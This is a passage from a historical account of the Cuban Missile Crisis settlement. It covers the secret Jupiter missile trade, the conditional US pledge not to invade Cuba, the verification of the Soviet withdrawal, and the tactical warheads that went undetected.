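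McNamara and Rusk told Congress in the following months that there had been no deal. Some senators, including John Stennis of Mississippi, did not believe them. Barry Goldwater asked on the Senate floor whether the withdrawal was part of "some kind of deal involving Cuba". General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, had guessed the truth from the timing, as had other air force leaders. He hinted to a congressman that "other factors" lay behind the removal and suggested that he "ask the Secretary of Defense". Nash calls the opposition in Congress a nuisance that careful testimony easily contained, and most newspapers reported the withdrawal as a switch to Polaris.

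### How the secret came out

| Year | Disclosure | What stayed hidden or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | *Thirteen Days* reports that Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin the missiles would soon be gone | The book denies any quid pro quo |
| 1970 | İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister in 1963, tells parliament that the Americans "had made a deal with the USSR" | How the Turks found out |
| 1980 | Bernstein, using newly declassified files, describes a "hedged promise" | How firm the promise was |
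| 1987 | The Kennedy Library begins releasing transcripts of the ExComm tapes; Rusk's letter about the UN plan becomes public | What Robert Kennedy had actually said |
| 1988 | Bundy describes the Oval Office meeting and the denials that followed | He still resists calling it a trade |
| 1989 | Sorensen admits that he cut the deal out of *Thirteen Days* | Dobrynin's own report |
| 1990s | Russian archives release Dobrynin's cables | The American notes to Turkey, still classified |

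The Americans who knew about the trade kept silent for a long time. "We denied in every forum that there was any deal," Bundy wrote, adding that as far as he knew, none of the nine who knew had told anyone else. Much of the pressure that brought the trade into the open came from outside this group. In 1987 the National Security Archive requested the government's files on the crisis and then sued for them, and the State Department had released two thousand documents by mid-1989. Dobrynin gave his own version at the 1989 Moscow conference. Around 2001, according to Burr and Nuti, officials withdrew many documents on the Jupiters from the open files and reclassified them.

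### What the secrecy cost

The deception of allies is well documented, but there is little sign that it did them lasting harm. The president gave Fanfani a false answer in person, and the Turks bargained over compensation without knowing what the Americans had already promised Moscow. The French government's supporters in the press accused Washington of selling out its allies and used this to justify France's own nuclear force. But France was already building that force, and Nash judges that the effect on the alliance was negligible. Italy and Turkey received better conventional weapons, and each got back more than two thousand skilled technicians. Nash objects mainly on principle, because the United States had bargained away part of its smaller allies' security, "however flawed the particular weapons", for the sake of its own.

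The secrecy also led some Americans to draw a false lesson from the crisis. Pentagon officials who did not know about the missile trade wrote a long study afterward, "Some Lessons from Cuba". It concluded that the United States had made the Soviets back down through an "integrated use of national power", as the National Security Archive reports. Historians also drew conclusions from an incomplete record, and changed their minds when the archives opened. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, finds that recent accounts treat the outcome less as an American victory than as a lucky draw that came close to catastrophe.

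Leslie Gelb, a journalist and former official who had directed the secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War, went further and argued that the myth of a victory by firmness alone made later presidents afraid to compromise with adversaries. This inference covers many decisions over many years and is hard to test. Vietnam, the obvious example, does not clearly support it. Lyndon Johnson did not know of the trade when he became president, and perhaps never learned of it. But McNamara, Rusk and Bundy did know, and in 1965 all three supported sending American troops to fight in Vietnam. George Ball, who also knew, opposed it. Knowing about the trade did not settle anyone's view of the war. The myth may have had more influence on the public, and so on what presidents thought voters would forgive.

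Khrushchev's embarrassment over Cuba was surely real, but the secrecy can explain only part of it. He is supposed to have suffered most from the secrecy, because he could not show that he had won anything over Turkey, and his colleagues removed him in October 1964. But the Presidium had discussed Dobrynin's report on 28 October 1962, so many of the men who turned on him knew about the Jupiters and were not impressed. A short history on the website Atomic Photographers attributes his fall partly to the embarrassment and quotes Dobrynin saying that the Soviet leadership felt "a blow to its prestige bordering on humiliation". It cites no record of the discussions in which his colleagues removed him.

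Khrushchev had less reason to keep the secret after April 1963, because the Jupiters were gone from Turkey and Kennedy could no longer cancel their removal if Moscow talked. He still kept quiet for his remaining eighteen months in office. Talking would have broken his word to a president with whom he was negotiating a nuclear test ban, and it would have shown Castro that he had traded Cuba's missiles for those in Turkey. Days after the crisis he told Novotný "I am of the opinion that we won", and based the claim chiefly on the American promise not to attack Cuba. He may have thought this a better argument than the removal of the Jupiters, which were worth little.

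The argument for secrecy, despite these costs, is that Kennedy could not have settled in the open. On 27 October Bundy told him that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliances thought an open trade would put the United States "in real trouble". The Turks had called a trade "anathema". Washington later needed months of talks and more military aid to get the Turkish generals to accept a withdrawal presented as an improvement, so they would hardly have agreed to a public swap overnight. Kennedy also felt pressure at home. In February 1963 he told the journalist Ben Bradlee that the 17,000 Soviet troops in Cuba looked different when one remembered the 27,000 American troops in Turkey. He asked Bradlee not to repeat this, saying "It isn't wise politically to understand Khrushchev's problems quite this way."

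Kennedy, though, thought an open trade was possible. He told his advisers that to any rational man "it will look like a very fair trade", and he held the plan for a UN appeal in reserve. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 936 from Rome, October 26*, the ambassador reported that removing the Italian Jupiters "would probably be manageable" if Washington consulted Italy early. The mild reaction of 1963 does not settle whether an open trade could have worked, because the public was reacting to a modernization and had not heard of a bargain. An open trade would probably have hurt Kennedy badly but might still have worked.

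Some of the secrecy is much easier to justify as necessary than the rest. It was necessary on the night of 27 October, when a public quarrel with Turkey could have used up the time for a settlement, and plausibly in the months until the missiles were out. But Kennedy did not have to smear Stevenson, who could have kept quiet about his own advice. Sorensen's editing of *Thirteen Days* is the hardest to justify, because by then both Kennedys were dead, the Jupiters had been gone for years, and he was mostly protecting a reputation.

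## What did the United States promise about invading Cuba, and was the promise binding?

President Kennedy promised in October 1962 not to invade Cuba, provided the United Nations could confirm that the Soviet weapons had been removed and would not return. The UN was never able to confirm this, and in November Kennedy added a condition about Cuba's own conduct. The two governments spent ten weeks trying to agree on a text and gave up in January 1963. American officials later concluded that the promise had no legal force, though the US government continued to treat it as a commitment. Because Kennedy and Khrushchev made the bargain largely in public, people have argued more about what the promise said than about whether it existed.

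### Four letters in three days

Khrushchev first asked for the promise on 26 October, in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He wanted Kennedy to declare that the United States would not invade Cuba or support any other force that intended to do so. The second part mattered to Moscow because of the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev did not make the promise depend on how Cuba behaved.

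Khrushchev asked for more the next day in his public *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*. Besides raising the issue of Turkey, he wanted the United States to pledge in the UN Security Council to respect Cuba's borders and sovereignty, not to interfere in its internal affairs, and to restrain anyone planning to attack Cuba from American soil or from a neighbouring country. The Soviet Union would make a matching pledge about Turkey.

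Kennedy offered much less. His reply that evening, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), presented his own terms as a reading of Khrushchev's first letter. The Soviet Union would remove its weapons under UN supervision and undertake not to bring in more. The United States would lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba", but only "upon the establishment of adequate arrangements through the United Nations" to ensure that the commitments were carried out and continued. Kennedy thought the two governments could complete these arrangements "within a couple of days". He did not mention exiles or Cuba's internal affairs.

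Khrushchev's acceptance on 28 October did not quite match Kennedy's offer. According to a 1970 White House memorandum published by the State Department, he wrote that he trusted Kennedy's statement that there would be "no attack, no invasion of Cuba" by the United States or other countries of the hemisphere. Kennedy had made no promise on behalf of other countries and had said only that he was confident they would do the same. Khrushchev agreed to let UN representatives verify the dismantling of the missiles, but he did not repeat that the American promise depended on it. If two companies had exchanged these letters, a court might well have found that they had not yet agreed.

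Kennedy did not dispute the differences. He replied before the official text of the acceptance had reached him, and in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) he called the two letters "firm undertakings" by both governments. Both men wanted to end the crisis that day, and an argument over wording could have prolonged it.

### Which weapons were offensive?

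The letters also left open which weapons the Soviet Union had to remove. Khrushchev never admitted that the missiles were offensive. On 26 October he had compared them to a cannon, which is defensive when it guards a border and offensive when it is massed with troops for an attack. Only people can attack, he argued, so missiles without an invading army were defensive. Kennedy's letter of the 27th instead covered all weapons "capable of offensive use", whatever their purpose. That could include almost any weapon that could reach another country.

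Khrushchev avoided the disagreement by offering to remove "the means which you regard as offensive". He didn't have to concede that the weapons were offensive, but the wording also let Kennedy decide which weapons the offer covered.

Kennedy soon used that freedom. The Soviet Union had also sent Cuba about thirty IL-28s, light jet bombers that it regarded as obsolete, and on 3 November Kennedy insisted that it remove them too. Khrushchev objected that they were not offensive and that Kennedy was making a new demand. On 12 November he asked how planes that could be shot down so easily without fighter cover could threaten the United States. This was a fair military argument, but it did not help him much, since he had agreed to remove what the Americans regarded as offensive. The demand was also not wholly new, because Kennedy had complained in his address of 22 October about jet bombers in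 Cuba that could carry nuclear weapons.

Some American officials doubted that the bombers were worth a dispute. According to the State Department's historians, Ball and Bundy considered treating them as a matter between the United States and Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers persuaded him to wait until the missiles had gone. On 8 November the Soviet negotiator in New York, First Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov, reported that all forty-two missiles had been removed and said the United States should now keep its side of the agreement. Kennedy kept the quarantine in place because of the bombers.

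Khrushchev gave his "gentleman's word" on 12 November that he would remove the bombers from Cuba later. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would lift the quarantine at once if Moscow ordered the bombers out and they left within thirty days. Khrushchev replied that thirty days was too short and asked for an end to American flights over Cuba. John McCloy, whom Kennedy had added to the negotiating team, then told Kuznetsov that without an agreement on the bombers there was no agreement on offensive weapons. The United States was also prepared to threaten a harsher quarantine. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the bombers within a month, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine that day.

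The two governments had settled the question of the IL-28 bombers without agreeing on a definition of offensive weapons. When Kennedy met Mikoyan at the White House at the end of November, he said that the agreement covered missiles, bombers and, eventually, the units that serviced or guarded them. According to the State Department's record, he added that he was not talking about the other military equipment in Cuba. Mikoyan answered that the Soviet Union would remove no weapons beyond those covered by the letters. Confusion in translation briefly made the two men think they disagreed.

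Kennedy's list did not include submarines. Earlier in November he had suspected the Soviets of building a submarine base in Cuba, and Kuznetsov had said the site was a fishing port. American negotiators had instructions to accept a Soviet assurance that there would be no such base. Soviet forces also had short-range missiles on the island, some with nuclear warheads, that could hit the American naval base at Guantánamo but not an American city. Kennedy and Khrushchev had not said in October whether their understanding covered such weapons.

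### How Kennedy narrowed the promise

Castro refused to admit UN inspectors, so Kennedy's condition of 27 October could not be met. Kennedy could have accepted the visible removal of the missiles instead, but he used the lack of inspection as a reason to withhold the formal promise. On 16 November he told his advisers that this put Khrushchev under "heavy pressure". He also raised the possibility of making a proposal he knew the Soviets would reject, which would give him grounds for withholding any assurance.

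The State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee* shows how little Kennedy wanted to commit himself. He did not want a protocol, a formal joint document, "but merely a statement of our position". The Americans would say that they would invade only if Cuba became a military threat to its neighbours or if civil war broke out there. They would understand among themselves that even this assurance covered just the next two years, roughly until the next presidential election. Rusk said that, with the necessary conditions included, the statement "comes out sounding as if we were all ready to invade".

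Kennedy set out the promise publicly on 20 November, at the press conference where he announced the end of the quarantine. He said there would be "peace in the Caribbean" if all offensive weapons left Cuba and stayed out of the hemisphere, under adequate verification, and if Cuba was not used "for the export of aggressive Communist purposes". He did not mention invasion in that sentence. He also repeated an earlier statement that the United States would "neither initiate nor permit aggression in this hemisphere". The promise now depended on Cuba's behaviour, which Moscow could influence but not control.

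The next day, according to an Associated Press story that Deseret News ran in 1997, Kennedy asked Ball on the telephone what a promise would stop the United States from doing if Cuba built up its arms, shot down American planes or attacked a friendly country such as Guatemala. Ball answered that if Cuba attacked, the United States could still act under the Rio Pact, the mutual defence treaty of the Americas, and Kennedy agreed that the promise could not override the pact. Later that day he told his advisers that the aim was "to reserve our right to invade Cuba" if there was a civil war there, if guerrillas were active in other Latin American countries, or if offensive weapons came back.

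Kennedy gave Khrushchev a softer version the same day. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he wrote that there need be no fear of an invasion "while matters take their present favorable course", but he did not say who would decide whether the course was still favorable.

The Associated Press described all this as a retreat from the October promise. That was unfair to Kennedy on inspection and new weapons, because his offer of 27 October had included both. But the conditions about guerrillas and civil war were new. They mattered a great deal because Cuba was already supporting revolutionaries abroad, and Washington would decide for itself when that support had gone too far.

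Mikoyan made this objection to Kennedy directly. He said that Kennedy had promised Khrushchev not to invade and that the United States, in the interpreter's words, was now "departing from its previous position" by attaching conditions about Cuba. He repeated Castro's question about who had given the United States the right to invade or not as it pleased. Kennedy replied that Castro was the one asking for guarantees. Kennedy feared another buildup, by the Soviets or even the Chinese, and the Soviet record published by the National Security Archive also shows him asking how he could know it would not happen again within a month.

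### The text that nobody could agree on

Moscow wanted the promise in a form that was hard to take back. Its negotiators first proposed a protocol including the Kennedy–Khrushchev letters and Cuba's position. McCloy told Kennedy that the Americans had "scared the Russians off" this idea by saying that Congress would have to approve it. Mikoyan then suggested that the American, Soviet and Cuban governments issue separate declarations for the Security Council to approve. Kennedy refused to have his ambassador vote for a declaration by Castro, and said Cuba must stay out of the negotiations.

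Leaving Cuba out did not solve the problem, because the two sides also disagreed about the American declaration. Mikoyan complained that the draft expressed only an intention, not a commitment. In early December, Soviet and American negotiators discussed the question for five and a half hours in New York. The Soviets objected to the reference to the Rio Pact because the United States could accuse Cuba of subversion, call that aggression, and attack. They thought Washington wanted a "free hand" to avoid its obligations.

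At about the same time, Kennedy told his advisers that he was "not going to rat on an agreement with the Russians", but that he would not give Castro a promise that let him operate "from an invulnerable base". A few days earlier, he had said he would rather have Soviet units in Cuba than give a formal assurance against invasion.

Kennedy's government was not in a hurry either. On 19 November, the State Department sent his advisers an intelligence paper titled "Negotiations on Cuba: The Advantages of Stalemate", according to the department's list of documents from that month, *November 1962*. In December, Kennedy let his negotiators seek a joint report to the Security Council, but on terms that the department's historians say Moscow was unlikely to accept. The talks therefore failed partly because Washington preferred no text to a strong one.

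On 11 December Khrushchev wrote personally to Kennedy that the Soviet Union had removed its missiles and bombers ahead of time, relying on Kennedy's assurance. He asked Kennedy to confirm the assurance at the UN without reservations and to register both sides' commitments there. He pointed out that anyone could see the missiles had gone, but the American commitment was "of a long-term nature", so the United States could never finish carrying it out. He also wanted the promise to hold "not only in the period of your stay in the White House", not knowing that Kennedy had privately talked of a two-year limit.

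In a brief reply on 14 December, Kennedy said he needed adequate assurances that the weapons were gone and would not return, and that Cuba would commit no aggressive acts in the hemisphere. He supposed that Khrushchev could accept this and left the details to the negotiators in New York, who made no progress. The Soviets turned down the joint report that day because the no-invasion promise was too qualified, the text mentioned American overflights, and Cuba had no part in it.

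The Soviets then suggested sending the Security Council the leaders' letters of 27 and 28 October. Washington was willing if it could add its press statements of 27 October and 20 November. The choice of documents would have determined the terms of the promise, because Khrushchev's acceptance alone described it as nearly unconditional, while Kennedy's November press conference added a new condition about Cuba's conduct.

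The two governments settled for a joint letter to the UN on 7 January 1963, which left out the promise not to invade Cuba. They said that they had not resolved all their problems, but that because of "the degree of understanding reached between them" the Security Council need not spend more time on the matter. Secretary-General Thant quoted the wording back to them in his *Letter Dated 8 January 1963 from the Secretary-General* and did not ask what the understanding was.

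### Was the promise binding?

Kissinger's staff called the understanding implicit in their 1970 memorandum, relying partly on what the two governments had done. The Soviets had removed their missiles and had apparently not brought them back, and the United States had not invaded. The staff did not quote Kennedy's press conference of 20 November 1962. In the late 1970s, when Soviet MiG-23 fighters appeared in Cuba, State Department lawyers searched the records again to establish what the two sides had agreed.

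After Antonio de la Cova wrote to Senator Jesse Helms asking about a "Kennedy-Khrushchev Executive Agreement of 1962", the State Department (1995) told him that there was no such agreement to disclose. It said there had never been "a formal, legally binding agreement", but that an understanding had grown out of written and oral exchanges between October 1962 and October 1963, and that later exchanges had reaffirmed it. The department also considered that the Soviet Union's commitments still applied to Russia and the other successor states.

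The department described the two sides' obligations unevenly. It wrote that the Soviet Union "undertook not to reintroduce offensive weapons" and that this included an "obligation" not to base or support nuclear submarines in Cuba. For the American side, it only quoted Kennedy's press conference, including his conditions. The mention of submarines also went beyond the two sides' letters of October 1962.

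The bargain could have been legally binding without a signed text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can consist of several related documents, and governments often make binding agreements by exchanging notes. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The usual test is whether a government intended to be legally bound. Khrushchev evidently did, since he asked to register the commitments at the UN, but Kennedy evidently did not, since he refused a protocol and insisted on conditions. Kennedy's position makes the department's 1995 conclusion the more convincing one, at least for the American promise.

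### Why both sides treated it as a commitment

Neither government could easily dismiss the American promise. Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union bound to keep missiles and bombers out of Cuba, and the assurance against invasion was the only thing he had offered in return that still mattered. Khrushchev could say that he had achieved something in Cuba only if the promise was real. His *Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* of 12 November already referred to "mutual obligations" that both sides were carrying out. Eight days later, in another message, he thanked Kennedy for confirming that the American commitment "remains firm and clear", though Kennedy was about to weaken it. Kuznetsov took the same line in New York. In a Soviet record of November 1962 published by the Cold War International History Project, which translates documents from Communist archives, he says that Moscow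 has "definite assurances" and that the question is how Washington will fulfil them.

The promise was also easy for Kennedy to keep. Rusk told the meeting of 16 November that "Khrushchev knows we are not going to invade Cuba", and Kennedy told Mikoyan that the United States could have invaded many times since 1960 and had not. He had wanted to avoid an invasion even when there were missiles on the island. The conditions let him keep the option of invading in an emergency and tell Americans that he had not guaranteed Castro's survival.

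Washington kept its promise not to invade Cuba, but it continued covert action against Castro. At the end of November 1962 Kennedy let Operation Mongoose, the covert programme against Cuba, continue only to gather intelligence. He reorganised covert operations after the crisis, and in June 1963 he approved a CIA plan that assumed there would be no invasion but aimed to put as much pressure as possible on Castro and to encourage Cubans who might overthrow him. The administration also tried to stop exiles from launching raids from American territory. The CIA plan would plainly have broken the promise Khrushchev requested on 27 October, not to interfere in Cuba's internal affairs, but Kennedy had never made that promise.

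Lyndon Johnson took over the policy without reexamining it when he became president in November 1963. He kept the promise, subject to Kennedy's conditions, and wanted the covert and economic campaign against Castro to be more effective.

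## How did each side check on the other without inspectors?

Castro refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, so the United States used ships and aircraft to check the Soviet withdrawal. This worked for the medium-range missiles but missed about a hundred smaller nuclear warheads, which the Soviets kept on the island until December 1962. American officials learned of these warheads for certain only thirty years later. Moscow never found a way to check that the United States would keep its promise not to invade.

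### Castro's refusal

Both leaders called for UN supervision in their letters, but on different terms. On 27 October Khrushchev proposed that people trusted by the Security Council check the withdrawals on the spot in Cuba and Turkey, and added that the two host governments would have to let them in. Kennedy did not mention Cuban consent in his reply. In the excerpts that the US State Department has published, Khrushchev offered verification again on 28 October and referred to his earlier letter, but did not explicitly repeat the condition about host governments.

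Nobody had asked Castro about inspections. In a broadcast to the Cuban people on 1 November, he rejected every form of international inspection, including a Soviet compromise that would have used the Red Cross, according to Realtime1960s' *Castro Rejects International Inspections* (1962). Officials in Washington thought he had timed the speech to present Mikoyan, who was about to arrive in Havana, with a settled decision.

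The University of Maryland's *Memorandum of Conversation between Castro and Mikoyan* (1962), the Soviet record of their 4 November meeting, shows Castro complaining that Moscow had agreed to inspections without even notifying him. He compared this with the Platt amendment, under which the United States had once controlled Cuba's foreign policy. Accepting inspectors, he said, would let Washington decide what Cuba could and could not do.

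On 5 November, according to a record also held by the University of Maryland, Mikoyan asked for much less. He argued that Soviet ships were Soviet territory, so UN observers could board them in Cuban ports, watch the loading and leave without inspecting anything Cuban. Castro asked why the observers could not do this at sea. He also pointed out that Khrushchev had made inspection subject to Cuba's consent, so Moscow would not break its word if Cuba refused. Mikoyan used the same argument with Kennedy at the end of the month.

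President Osvaldo Dorticós gave Cuba's final answer that evening. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, A.I. Mikoyan with Osvaldo Dorticos, Ernesto Guevara* (1962), he ruled out inspection on Cuban territory, in its airspace and in its ports, but conceded that Cuba had no right to oppose inspection on the high seas. He also offered to consider inspection in Cuba if the UN inspected the United States and other countries around the Caribbean at the same time. Carlos Rafael Rodríguez, another Cuban leader, suggested that the inspectors visit camps where exiles trained, including some in Florida, but not the rocket site at Cape Canaveral.

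Inspections of American territory would have given Cuba some means of checking the American promise not to invade. Mikoyan liked the idea but expected Washington to refuse, and he valued it mainly as a way to put the Americans on the defensive at the UN. Kennedy later objected, correctly, that the October letters had not mentioned such inspections.

### Missiles on deck

The checking took place on the open sea, much as Castro had suggested. Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck, where American ships and aircraft could see them. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 12 November that the captains on both sides had cooperated well.

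According to David Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (2007), the first missile transporters left Cuba on 5 November, and by the 10th the Americans had counted 33 of them on eight ships. This matched the 33 missiles they had photographed on the island. Soviet officials, however, said they had sent 42. American analysts had never seen the other nine on the island, but they found no compelling reason to doubt the Soviet figure, so the administration accepted it.

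Mikoyan described the inspection at sea differently to different people. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of A I Mikoyan’s Conversation with Comrades F Castro* (1962) records him assuring Castro on 22 November that "there was no real inspection" and that the Americans had seen only "boxes kind of like coffins". A week later he told Kennedy that American officers had confirmed the removal. He had reason to play down the inspection to Castro, who thought Moscow had given away too much. The Americans had not boarded the ships, but their count was much better than no check at all.

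In a draft declaration of 26 November, the US government (1962) said that the promised UN verification had "not been fulfilled" but that the two sides had arranged a "minimum inspection procedure". That procedure did not cover warheads. When McCloy asked Kuznetsov in early November how the Soviets could satisfy the US that the warheads had left, Kuznetsov called it a question of detail. According to the US State Department, he told McCloy there should be no doubt about the warheads, "if warheads are indeed in Cuba".

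### Flights over Cuba

The United States could confirm that the missiles had left by counting them on ships, but it relied on reconnaissance flights to check that no others arrived. These flights were dangerous. On 27 October a missile crew had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) says that the troops feared the plane would find the nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the same day, and Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether such a plane might be mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

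On 5 November Castro told Mikoyan that Cuba was letting American planes take photographs because the Soviet government had asked it to. The flights therefore depended on Soviet help, although Moscow denounced them as illegal. This arrangement nearly failed in mid-November, when Castro ordered his forces to fire on the planes.

Kennedy told Mikoyan on 29 November that he would continue the flights over Cuba until he had another satisfactory means of verification. According to the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between J Kennedy and A I Mikoyan* (1962), he said he had stopped the low-level flights and that infrequent high-altitude flights should not worry Castro much. Mikoyan called the high flights "also hooliganism only at greater altitudes". He had heard that American cameras could photograph Cuba from outside its airspace, but Kennedy said they could not see at such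 an angle.

Stopping the low flights reduced the danger but gave the Americans less information. A low-level flight on 25 October had photographed the first launcher for the Luna, a short-range rocket that Americans called the Frog. High-altitude photographs had not confirmed refugees' reports of it. In January 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for low flights again, partly to find out whether the Lunas had gone. Kennedy and most of his advisers, though not Rusk, thought the risk too great. They had no good response if Cuba shot down another plane.

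Kennedy also needed photographs to convince Americans. On 29 October he had predicted that within a week people would be asking, "how do you know they've left?" Cuban exiles claimed that Moscow had sent at least eighty long-range missiles and hidden dozens of them in caves. Kennedy showed Mikoyan a newspaper map of one such cave and both men laughed, but Kennedy said he still had to answer the charge. In February 1963 McNamara answered it in a televised briefing with dozens of reconnaissance photographs. The criticism in Congress soon faded, but the CIA complained that the briefing had revealed too much about its methods.

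### The warheads nobody saw

Coleman compares what American intelligence reported with what former Soviet officers and Russian archives later revealed.

| | In Cuba in October 1962 | What the Americans found |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles | 42 | 33 |
| Luna rockets | 36, with 12 nuclear warheads | Launchers, and an estimated 24 to 36 rockets, but no warheads |
| Short-range cruise missiles | Two types, one with 80 nuclear warheads | 150 missiles, all taken for conventional coastal defence |
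| Nuclear bombs for the IL-28s | 6 | None |
| Soviet troops | More than 42,000 | About 17,000, later raised to 22,000 |

The Soviets also had four nuclear mines. The worst intelligence failure involved cruise missiles with warheads of 5 to 12 kilotons, meant to hit the base at Guantánamo and beaches where Americans might land. Analysts had counted the cruise missiles in Cuba fairly accurately but had not noticed that there were two kinds.

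Soviet leaders repeatedly and falsely said that the warheads had left Cuba. Khrushchev told the British ambassador so on 12 November, Kuznetsov told the American negotiators the same thing three times in the following week, and Khrushchev told Kennedy on 20 November that "all the nuclear weapons have been taken away from Cuba". On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that the tactical warheads were still there, in Soviet hands, and that the Americans did not know.

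Castro wanted to keep the nuclear warheads. Mikoyan said that Soviet law forbade giving nuclear weapons to anyone, and that Moscow was taking the warheads home "not because of the American demands" but by its own choice. The law may have been an excuse. Earlier that month the Soviet defence minister had told General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, that Moscow had not yet decided what to do with the warheads, which would be odd if the law settled the matter. According to Coleman, Khrushchev apparently decided after learning on 15 November that Castro had ordered his forces to shoot at American planes. Pliev received the order to send everything back on the 20th, the day of Khrushchev's false assurance to Kennedy.

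Historians disagree about whether the warheads left on 1, 4 or 25 December. American planes photographed ten Luna transporters on a pier at Mariel on the 26th, but nobody in Washington knew that the warheads had gone, because nobody had confirmed that they were in Cuba. General Anatoli Gribkov, who had helped organise the Soviet deployment, disclosed their presence at a conference in Havana in January 1992. He also seemed at first to claim that Pliev could have fired them on his own authority, but historians later showed that Pliev needed an order from Moscow.

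### What risk did Kennedy accept?

After the conference McNamara said "we never in the world believed" that Khrushchev had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Garthoff, who had worked at the State Department in 1962, agreed that officials had not assumed the short-range missiles carried nuclear warheads. Coleman disputes this for the Luna, one of those missiles. Kennedy knew by 26 October that there was a Luna launcher in Cuba, and the CIA advised officials to assume that warheads were on the island. The Luna was so inaccurate, missing by hundreds of metres, that it made little military sense without a nuclear warhead. On 28 October the Joint Chiefs asked the admiral planning an invasion whether his forces should carry tactical nuclear weapons too. They later let him take launchers but required their approval for warheads.

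Coleman shows convincingly that officials planned as if the Lunas might be nuclear, but he cannot show how many of them believed it. McNamara's memory is unreliable on this point, since he said at the February 1963 briefing that he believed nuclear warheads had entered Cuba and left again. But he may have meant only the warheads for the medium-range missiles.

The White House chose not to press for the removal of the short-range missiles. The Americans had at first demanded that all surface-to-surface missiles leave Cuba. When Nitze pointed out on 7 November that this included the Lunas (FROGs), McNamara answered "we didn't mean the FROGs", and Bundy warned that a new demand would look like a squeeze. Three weeks later Kennedy accepted that the missiles would probably stay, because he still did not want to give the formal guarantee against invasion that might have got them removed. Bundy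 thought the remaining problem was mostly public relations, because Americans would not understand that these were "not the missiles we've had on our mind".

This was a reasonable choice given what Kennedy knew, because the Lunas could not reach Florida and mattered mainly if he invaded. But the risk was greater than he thought, because he did not know about the eighty cruise-missile warheads. American preparations for an invasion peaked on 15 November, when all the tactical warheads were still in Cuba. Garthoff thought that if Washington had known about them, doubts about whether they had all left would have "seriously plagued" the settlement. Not knowing about the warheads may therefore have made the settlement easier, but it also made a possible invasion much more dangerous.

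### Checking a promise not to invade

Khrushchev had complained in his letter of 11 December that the American promise was harder to verify than his own. Soviet crews could remove a missile once, and an American pilot could photograph the empty site. But the United States could refrain from invading Cuba in December and still invade in January. Khrushchev called the American promise "a sort of litmus paper" that would show whether the two countries could trust each other elsewhere.

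The Soviet Union had also made a lasting promise, never to bring the weapons back, and Kennedy worried about this as much as Khrushchev worried about an invasion. Kennedy could keep sending planes to check. The Soviets and Cubans could watch for ships and troops gathering, and Mikoyan reminded Castro that the Americans had been preparing to land 20,000 marines in an operation code-named Ortsac. Such signs were hard to interpret, since in November the Joint Chiefs were preparing to invade even though Kennedy did not intend to unless the settlement collapsed.

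Moscow relied partly on deterring an invasion. Mikoyan promised Castro all the Soviet forces' non-nuclear weapons, including their newest tanks, and Castro asked him not to hurry the troops home. These forces did not help Khrushchev predict what a future president would do, but they gave that president a reason to keep the promise not to invade.

### Why the missiles were easier to check

Mikoyan told Castro in November that "you cannot hide military bases but you can easily hide nuclear warheads". The medium-range missiles needed large transporters and prepared launch sites, and there were few enough sites that aircraft could cover them quickly. In August, a six-minute U-2 flight over Cuba had brought back 928 photographs, in which analysts found eight anti-aircraft missile sites.

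The Soviets also hid the missiles badly. Their specialists had promised Khrushchev that palm forests would conceal them, but Cuba had practically none. Castro complained that nobody had asked the Cubans, who could have put the missiles in false poultry sheds with sliding roofs. But Soviet troops learned quickly. They left the Lunas in the open until low-level flights began on 23 October, then started to camouflage them.

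Warheads were much harder to find. Rusk told senators that one might be five or six feet long, and the Soviets could keep it in a bunker or a cave. The Americans took radiation readings from helicopters hovering over departing ships, but the CIA judged all such evidence too ambiguous to settle whether there had been warheads in Cuba. Aerial photography worked best on large objects at a few fixed places, such as the new construction that American planes photographed in the harbour at Cienfuegos in 1970.

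## What happened at Cienfuegos in 1970, and how was the understanding reaffirmed?

In late summer 1970 the Soviet navy brought a submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, to Cienfuegos, while barracks went up on an island in the bay. Nixon and Kissinger made their demands mostly in private. The tender left the port on 10 October, about two weeks after Kissinger first complained to Dobrynin. By the end of the month Moscow had told Washington that it had no submarine base in Cuba, would not have one, and would keep strictly to the 1962 understanding. The two governments never agreed on a list of what counted as a base.

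### A question in August

On 4 August Vorontsov brought Kissinger the Soviet note, in which Moscow complained that Cuban exiles were uniting and resuming sabotage from American territory, and that American officials had made ambiguous statements about Cuba. When Kissinger asked what had prompted this, Vorontsov mentioned press stories about American determination to defend Guantánamo and about Soviet buildups in Cuba, which he called incorrect. He took the understanding to mean that the United States would not invade Cuba by force, and said that an oral confirmation would be enough. In Kissinger's record of the meeting, neither man mentions ships.

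Kissinger suspected nothing. In his memoirs, which the Office of the Historian quotes in its *Editorial Note*, he admits to "complacency" and recalls speculating with Nixon that the message was a goodwill gesture before a summit. He also wrote to Nixon in a memorandum of the same day, *Soviet Note on the Middle East* (1970), that he had told Dobrynin that a recent message about Soviet forces in Egypt was constructive. On 5 August the FBI reported that exiles in Miami had hired two boats to sink a Soviet tanker. The Coast Guard sent a cutter to escort the only Soviet ship known to be due in those waters, and other crews searched for the exiles' boats until the 8th without finding them.

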